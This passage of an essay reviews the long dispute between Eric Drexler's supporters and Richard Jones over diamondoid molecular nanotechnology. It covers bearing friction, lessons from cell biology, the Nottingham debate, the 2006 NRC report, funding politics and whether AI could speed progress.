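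The idea depends on symmetry. Suppose one ring of atoms turns inside another. If the atoms of the two rings line up, they all have to pass over each other's bumps at once, and the bearing sticks. If the number of atoms in each ring is chosen well, some atoms are pushed backward while others are pushed forward, and the forces nearly cancel. The rings may still attract each other strongly, but this does not stop them turning, because the area of contact stays the same.

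Phoenix used figures from Drexler's graphs to show that such a bearing did not need an exact fit. The gap could vary by 0.6 ångström, and for most designs the energy barrier to turning would stay far below a zeptojoule (10⁻²¹ joules). At room temperature the thermal energy, kT, is about four zeptojoules, so heat alone would carry the ring over the barrier.

Jones asked Phoenix to work out the stresses in a tight-fitting bearing. Phoenix found that changing the separation between the surfaces by 0.1 ångström changes the force by about a factor of two. Jones replied that the force therefore rises roughly exponentially and soon reaches tenths of a nanonewton per atom. He said that Harrison and colleagues' simulations of sliding diamond gave friction coefficients above 0.1 in that range, so the bearing would no longer be nearly frictionless. He also thought the strain might help the surfaces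 react together. The strain energy was only about a tenth of a typical bond energy, but atoms can rearrange without first breaking a bond completely.

Phoenix answered that designers could loosen the fit and needed only a few bearings that worked. He challenged Jones to show that no bearing smaller than 10 nanometres was possible, which Jones had never claimed.

Another problem is that the cancellation of forces assumes that atoms stay in place. A real atom can be pushed aside and spring back, turning kinetic energy into heat. A commenter named Hal had calculated in 1993 that static friction in one of Drexler's bearings might be up to 12 orders of magnitude higher than Drexler's estimate, depending on how stiff the atoms were. He guessed that the true increase was modest because the bearing's ring was probably quite stiff. Since Drexler's estimate was close to zero, even a very large multiple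 of it could be harmless.

Freitas and Merkle point out that designers had long known about sticking: Richard Feynman suggested running tiny bearings dry in 1959, and Drexler analysed the symmetry of low-friction bearings in 1987. This shows they took the problem seriously, but not that their numbers were right. Jones later wrote that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where he could compare them with simulations. In *Evaluating The Friction Of Rotary Joints In Molecular Machines*, Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) developed a way to calculate such friction with less computation, by inferring the drag on a bearing from its random fluctuations in a simulation.

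### What cells prove

Jones thought Drexler's most compelling argument was that living cells are full of nanoscale machines, so such machines must be possible. Drexler then argued that engineers should be able to do much better than evolution, because they can design deliberately and use diamond, while evolution relied on chance and soft proteins. Jones accepted the first step but rejected the claim that engineers should be able to do much better. In a 2009 blog comment, reprinted as *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense*, he described *Soft Machines* as essentially a refutation of this argument from biology.

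His reason was that a cell's machines work on a different principle. An ordinary machine follows Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration. A protein in water follows the Langevin equation:

m(dv/dt) = F − γv + ξ(t)

F is any steady driving force, γv is the drag from the water, and ξ(t) is the random push from water molecules. The inertial term on the left-hand side is almost zero, so drag and random pushes dominate.

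Cells use both the pushes and the stickiness. In self-assembly, heat shakes molecules into one arrangement after another until their sticky patches meet and hold. In muscle, collisions with the surrounding water make the protein change shape, which is possible only because it is floppy. Jones's favourite example was ATP synthase, the rotating enzyme that makes the cell's fuel. He said it converts energy with more than 95% efficiency. These machines depend on their flexibility, which rigid versions would lack.

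Jones also argued that evolution should have come closest to the best solutions at this scale, because nanoscale machines evolved first and have had the longest time to improve. Phoenix asked on another blog why, in that case, organisms had never evolved to make graphite, which is very strong and which chemists had made in small sheets. Jones replied on Soft Machines that small organisms usually need toughness and self-repair more than strength, and that a large sheet is strong only if it has few defects. Long chain molecules are much easier to make without defects.

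Drexler's third, stronger complaint was that evolution has only ever worked in water, so its success there is weak evidence about dry machines. Jones agreed that a design can be optimal only for a particular environment, and said he "wouldn't exclude the possibility" that Drexler's machines would work at 3 K in an ultra-high vacuum. But he found working in water at room temperature more interesting, especially for medicine.

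This concession considerably limits the argument from biology, because proteins may be the best machines for warm water, but a sealed factory does not have to work there. Commenting on Jones's blog, Hal called the 3 K case a red herring because Drexler and Freitas had designed for room temperature. He suggested a device with a dry interior and a surface suited to the body, such as Freitas's proposed artificial red blood cell. Jones answered that proteins would stick to the surface, provoke the body's defences and clog the valves. Hal replied that the device needed to admit only small molecules, so a soft coating could keep the proteins away.

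### The Nottingham debate

Jones put his case to Drexler's supporters at the University of Nottingham on 26 August 2005, and Moriarty also took part. The main speakers on the other side were J. Storrs Hall, chief scientist of the simulation company Nanorex, and David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing.

Hall drew the opposite conclusion from biology. He said that cats have no wheels and fish have no propellers, but bacteria have propellers, and ATP synthase has a motor and a shaft. Evolution produced rotating machinery only at the nanoscale, which suggested to him that the physics there favours mechanical engineering. This is a good reply to any claim that rotating parts cannot work at that size, but it does not show that rigid, dry ones would work.

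Hall also showed a simulated gearbox of the kind Jones had asked for. He said it could transmit more than 90% of its input power, although its shafts were springy enough to make it oscillate. Peter Feibelman, in the audience, objected that the force fields in such simulations (the formulas for the forces between atoms) are typically terrible unless someone has checked them against experiment. Hall largely agreed and said he was developing a better force field. Jones asked whether the simulations could reproduce how real surfaces rearrange.

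Another audience member asked about friction and how to keep such a factory free of defects. Forrest said a factory able to build with atomic precision could also keep contaminants out, though he admitted hydrogen would slowly diffuse through the walls and a cosmic ray would occasionally knock out a conveyor. Jones thought contamination was a more serious problem than friction between clean surfaces. A stray molecule caught between moving parts could set off uncontrolled reactions, and most simulations assumed perfect surfaces.

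### Six research questions

Jones thought the Nottingham debate had begun to address the real issues. That December, he turned his objections into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*.

| Problem | What Jones wanted |
|---|---|
| Small diamond parts may rearrange their surfaces | Quantum-chemical calculations of their stability |
| Heat makes parts wobble | Simulations of complex machines in which the mountings wobble too |
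| Friction turns motion into heat | Use of newer friction research, and simulations of simple driven machines |
| The motor is only an outline | A design specifying every atom, then tests of it |
| Sealed machines must exchange material with the outside | A rigid valve that admits one chosen molecule and no water or oxygen |
| Nobody has a route from present tools | Experiments with scanning probes, or a concrete plan for moving from soft machines to hard ones |

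Several of these problems would make each other worse. Friction in a densely packed machine produces heat, and heat makes it easier for strained parts to rearrange. Drexler's electric motor picks up charge as electrons tunnel across a narrow gap between different materials. The tunnelling current typically changes about tenfold for each ångström change in the gap, so a wobble of a tenth of an ångström would change the current by roughly a quarter.

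Jones also updated his point about tolerances. Drexler had shown that the tip of a positioning arm could stay within an atom's width of its target. Jones agreed that the machine needed this precision to work, but doubted that it was enough. Hall's gearbox did not resolve this doubt, because Nanorex's software held some points of its structures perfectly still, while a real machine's supports would also shake.

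The valve was a particularly demanding request because Jones thought a sealed factory would need to exclude water and oxygen almost perfectly. Cells have pumps that select one kind of molecule, but these are flexible, and a calcium pump can occasionally let the wrong ion through. A reader proposed a more modest target, a valve that admits acetylene and rejects oxygen, water and carbon dioxide with a very low error rate.

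In the comments, Jones compared the post to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal to develop Drexler's technology. He would reject the proposal but suggest awarding $2 million for these preliminary studies, and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

In the Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, Freitas and Merkle added Jones's and Moriarty's concerns to their own list of unsolved problems. They asked whether small diamond parts would keep their shape, and called for quantum-chemical calculations because simpler simulations could not settle the question. They also estimated that in a typical ultra-high vacuum a stray molecule would spoil an exposed reactive site after about 1,000 seconds. They suggested working in a very small chamber, because at the same pressure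 a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres would contain, on average, less than one stray molecule.

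## Whether the quarrel held back molecular nanotechnology

In 1986 Drexler predicted molecular assemblers within 30 years, according to Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025. Both dates have passed, and no one has built an assembler. Many of Drexler's supporters blame the American scientific establishment, while Jones thinks they underestimated the difficulty and drew the wrong lessons from biology.

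### The charge against Smalley and the NNI

After the C&EN letters, the Foresight Institute made the accusation in *Is the Revolution Real?* It called Smalley the leading scientific spokesman for the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) and claimed that the NNI had rejected Drexler's programme on false arguments, "thwarting students and crippling research". None of the two dozen presentations at the NNI's 2003 conference discussed the programme, and it received "nil" in direct government funding. Foresight suspected that Smalley was protecting his own research funding, and that some chemists felt threatened because their careers depended on the older chemistry.

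J. Storrs (Josh) Hall, who argued Drexler's side at Nottingham, still takes a similar view. Jones discusses it in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a Soft Machines review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*. Jones paraphrases Hall as blaming a conspiracy by the scientific establishment. Becker quotes Hall as saying that $1 billion a year for a decade would have made the technology work.

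The best evidence of deliberate exclusion comes from the drafting of the 2003 nanotechnology act. One version called for a study of the technical merits of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and research agenda if possible. As The New Atlantis reported in early 2004, the final act required only a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, which chemists had already shown. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president called Drexler's ideas "comic relief". This political interference came from industry, and The New Atlantis did not connect Smalley with it.

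### The 2006 report

Congress gave its narrower question to the National Research Council (NRC), which advises the US government on science. The NRC committee held a workshop in February 2005 and found that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices. It then chose to consider whether a manufacturing system could build complex products with molecular precision, a broader question close to the one Congress had dropped.

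The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found Drexler's proposals hard to judge because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. His arguments used accepted science but described devices that nobody could yet build. A model could show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, so the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. The report compared them with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rocket travel and with then-current studies of space elevators. These comparisons suggest different outcomes, since rockets have reached space but nobody has built a space elevator.

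The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such a system could perform, or its error rate, speed or efficiency. It called for basic experiments and proof-of-principle studies, and for funding researchers who could produce demonstrations that tested the theory.

This does not support Smalley's "never". Drexler's summary of the report, that research in this direction "deserves support", is roughly fair but leaves out the condition about demonstrations.

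The government seems to have done little with the advice. In January 2010 Adam Keiper, editor of The New Atlantis, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the exploratory experiments. Foresight Institute's *Recent commentary* reprints remarks in which Drexler said he had seen no federal document that acknowledged the committee's conclusions.

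### Support that did exist

The exclusion was only partial. Between October 2005 and December 2006, researchers held four workshops to draw up a roadmap for atomically precise manufacturing. According to Foresight Institute's *Proceedings of the Roadmap Working Group* (2007), the Battelle Memorial Foundation sponsored the meetings after the first, and three US national laboratories hosted them. The proceedings include a paper on mechanosynthesis, and the institute's *Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007) lists Jones among the participants.

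Around 2005, Jones argued in Soft Machines' *Politics and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* that the NNI's agencies were already funding work Drexler should welcome. His examples included Ned Seeman, who built structures from DNA, and Carlo Montemagno, who put biological motors into artificial devices. Drexler himself recommended starting with biological methods. Jones also warned against politicians overruling scientists, citing Trofim Lysenko, who appealed to Stalin and set Soviet biology back by a generation.

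The Lysenko comparison is unfair to supporters who had wanted a scientific study. The point about funding is better, but it covers only the first stage of Drexler's plan, because a grant for DNA structures does not fund research into whether a diamond bearing turns.

Dexter Johnson doubted that money was the main obstacle. In IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?*, he pointed out that Moriarty had secured funding for experiments in Britain while Freitas and Merkle kept publishing theory. That one British grant shows that a physicist with a good experimental proposal could find money somewhere, though not what an American agency would have done.

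CBN Nano Technologies' recent success with reactions on silicon somewhat supports Hall's side, because it came after an organisation committed itself to mechanosynthesis. The result doesn't show that Hall's $10 billion would have been enough to build a factory.

### Jones's three explanations

Jones gave his fullest answer in *The slow road to digital matter*, an essay on his blog, Soft Machines. The essay came after his Becker review, which the blog lists below it, and was online by June 2026. He wrote the review around the turn of 2026, since it looks back on the books he read in 2025.

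In the essay, Jones sorts the explanations for slow progress into political, practical and conceptual ones. The political explanation is that a conservative establishment feared disruption and diverted money to ordinary materials science. The practical explanation is that Drexler and his followers, working mostly in theory, underestimated how hard the machines would be to make. The conceptual explanation is that cells prove nanoscale machines are possible, but Drexler copied the wrong kind of machine.

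Jones rejects the political explanation, partly because science is decentralised. Eminent scientists have influence, he writes, but "proving Nobel Laureates wrong is a great route to career success". Success would bring that reward, but a young chemist would first have needed a grant and a laboratory, and might have had to get them from reviewers who agreed with Smalley. However, Smalley died in 2005, so his personal authority is a poor explanation for the last two decades.

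Jones sees little practical progress on the six challenges he set in 2005, and in the review he calls progress towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology "close to zero". This is a little harsh given the silicon experiments, which are the kind of scanning-probe work he had asked for. But no one has built the motor or the selective valve on his list.

The practical explanation is stronger for a dry, sealed factory, while the conceptual explanation is most convincing for Kurzweil's nanobots, which would travel through the bloodstream and read the state of the brain.

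### Whether other countries followed the American lead

Jones also objects that the political explanation is parochial, because an American quarrel did not constrain scientists in Europe, Japan, Korea or China. If the technology were easy, he asks, why hasn't China developed it by now?

Other countries also had money for nanoscale research. The National Research Council found in 2006 that Japan and the European Union were each spending about as much on it as the United States, roughly $1 billion a year. The American share of published papers had fallen from 40% in the early 1990s to under 30% in 2004. Jones estimated in 2010 that the United States did between a quarter and a third of the world's nanotechnology.

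But Hall's programme would also have cost $1 billion a year. To run it, Japan would have had to spend its entire nanotechnology budget on an idea that no one had demonstrated. A government could refuse to do that without any conspiracy, and its refusal would be weak evidence about whether the idea works.

Other governments may also have copied American priorities. Lane and Kalil (2005), who had championed the NNI in the Clinton White House, wrote that the United States made a major early commitment in 2000 and then led the world in research. Officials elsewhere who wanted to keep up could have adopted the American definition of the field, including its omissions. Scientists abroad also read Scientific American and C&EN.

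Copying is a less convincing explanation for the lack of small projects, because dozens of countries could have afforded the $2 million Jones had suggested for preliminary studies. Moriarty's grant is consistent with Jones's recollection that the debate was much less heated outside the United States, and that many experimental scientists there found the ideas exciting but thought the practical difficulties were badly underestimated.

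When Jones first made this argument in 2010, Foresight replied on its blog that political games were depriving the United States of the lead in one of the century's most important technologies. If politics had been the main obstacle, a country without the quarrel should be well ahead by now. The recent reactions on silicon did come from Canada, but the programme there is small, and its papers' co-authors include Drexler's American allies.

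Jones's argument therefore works well against the idea that molecular nanotechnology was easy and only American politics stopped it. It is much weaker against the claim that the technology is possible but hard and expensive, because no country has paid for a serious attempt.

### What Jones credits to Drexler

Jones agrees with part of the complaint. In the review on Soft Machines, he writes that the American scientific establishment unfairly "marginalised, even derided" Drexler as the government programme got under way. He credits Drexler with drawing attention to nanotechnology's potential and with seeing early that cell biology shows complex nanoscale machines are possible. He still thinks Drexler was wrong on many points, but "interestingly wrong".

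Jones had earlier defended Drexler against the popular story that he had merely publicised the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 vision. In *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, written for Soft Machines in early 2010, Jones argued that Feynman had touched on biology only superficially, while Drexler's early work drew heavily on the ribosome and other cellular machines. When a reader suggested that Jones and Drexler now agreed on how to develop the technology, Jones answered that there was "very little difference" between them on which directions were interesting. They still disagreed about where those directions would lead.

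### The record of soft nanotechnology

Jones cites three successes from the biological route. One is DNA nanotechnology, which Seeman founded and which uses the rules by which DNA strands pair up. A designer chooses the sequences so that each strand sticks only to its intended partners, and the strands then assemble themselves into a planned shape in warm, salty water. Jones calls this a version of digitally specified matter, though in a narrow range of materials.

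Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on synthetic molecular motors. In his best-known design, light twists one half of a molecule around a double bond, and heat then moves it past a point where it cannot easily turn back. Repeating the two steps rotates it in one direction. The motor uses thermal motion, which Drexler's machines would have to resist.

The most widely used example is the fatty particle that carries messenger RNA (mRNA) in the Covid vaccines from Moderna and BioNTech. The particles assemble themselves around the RNA and protect it until a cell takes them in. Acid inside the cell then changes the charge on some of the fats, which helps release the RNA.

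This shows that another route produces useful things, but it doesn't test whether a diamond gear would turn or seize. The comparison between the routes is also uneven, because governments and companies funded the other route far more heavily. Drexler can also fairly count DNA nanotechnology as progress on the first stage of his plan.

Soft nanotechnology has not achieved everything that Jones means by radical nanotechnology either. A vaccine particle delivers its cargo and falls apart, so it is far from a fully functional machine. Jones says that researchers have demonstrated DNA structures and synthetic motors in the laboratory, but that neither has reached mass use.

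The NRC committee also found that simple self-assembly is limited because it cannot correct mistakes. If one join in 10,000 goes wrong, a structure of 1,000 parts comes out perfect about 90% of the time, but one of 100,000 parts only about once in 22,000 attempts. The random motion that brings the parts together also causes some of the errors. Cooling reduces these errors but soon makes assembly too slow. Cells limit errors by sorting their components and correcting mistakes. The committee also mentioned restricting how the parts can move, which is close to Drexler's idea.

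### Whether AI would help

Jones ends *The slow road to digital matter* by discussing the hope in Silicon Valley that artificial general intelligence will quickly develop molecular nanotechnology. He thinks this might be plausible if politics had caused the delay. But he writes that if Drexler's programme took the wrong lessons from biology, "it's not clear that AI will help".

Drexler's side has long disagreed about what the main obstacles are. An Oxford Martin School page on atomically precise manufacturing describes the greatest challenges as "institutional and informational" rather than technical or scientific. On that view, AI could do much of the missing design work. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal, but counts AI protein design and automated laboratories among the foundations now in place.

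AI has also begun to help with the laboratory work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system, developed by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. Mechanosynthesis needs a great deal of this positioning, though a tool must also make and break the right bonds.

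AI has had its clearest success at the molecular scale in protein design, which favours Jones's route. The models were trained on well over a hundred thousand protein structures that biologists had already measured. Nobody has a comparable collection of working diamond machine parts, so an AI designing them would have to rely much more on calculation.

Five of the six challenges Jones posed in 2005 call mainly for simulations or detailed designs. AI could speed up that work even if Jones is right about biology, and the results might show that he is right.
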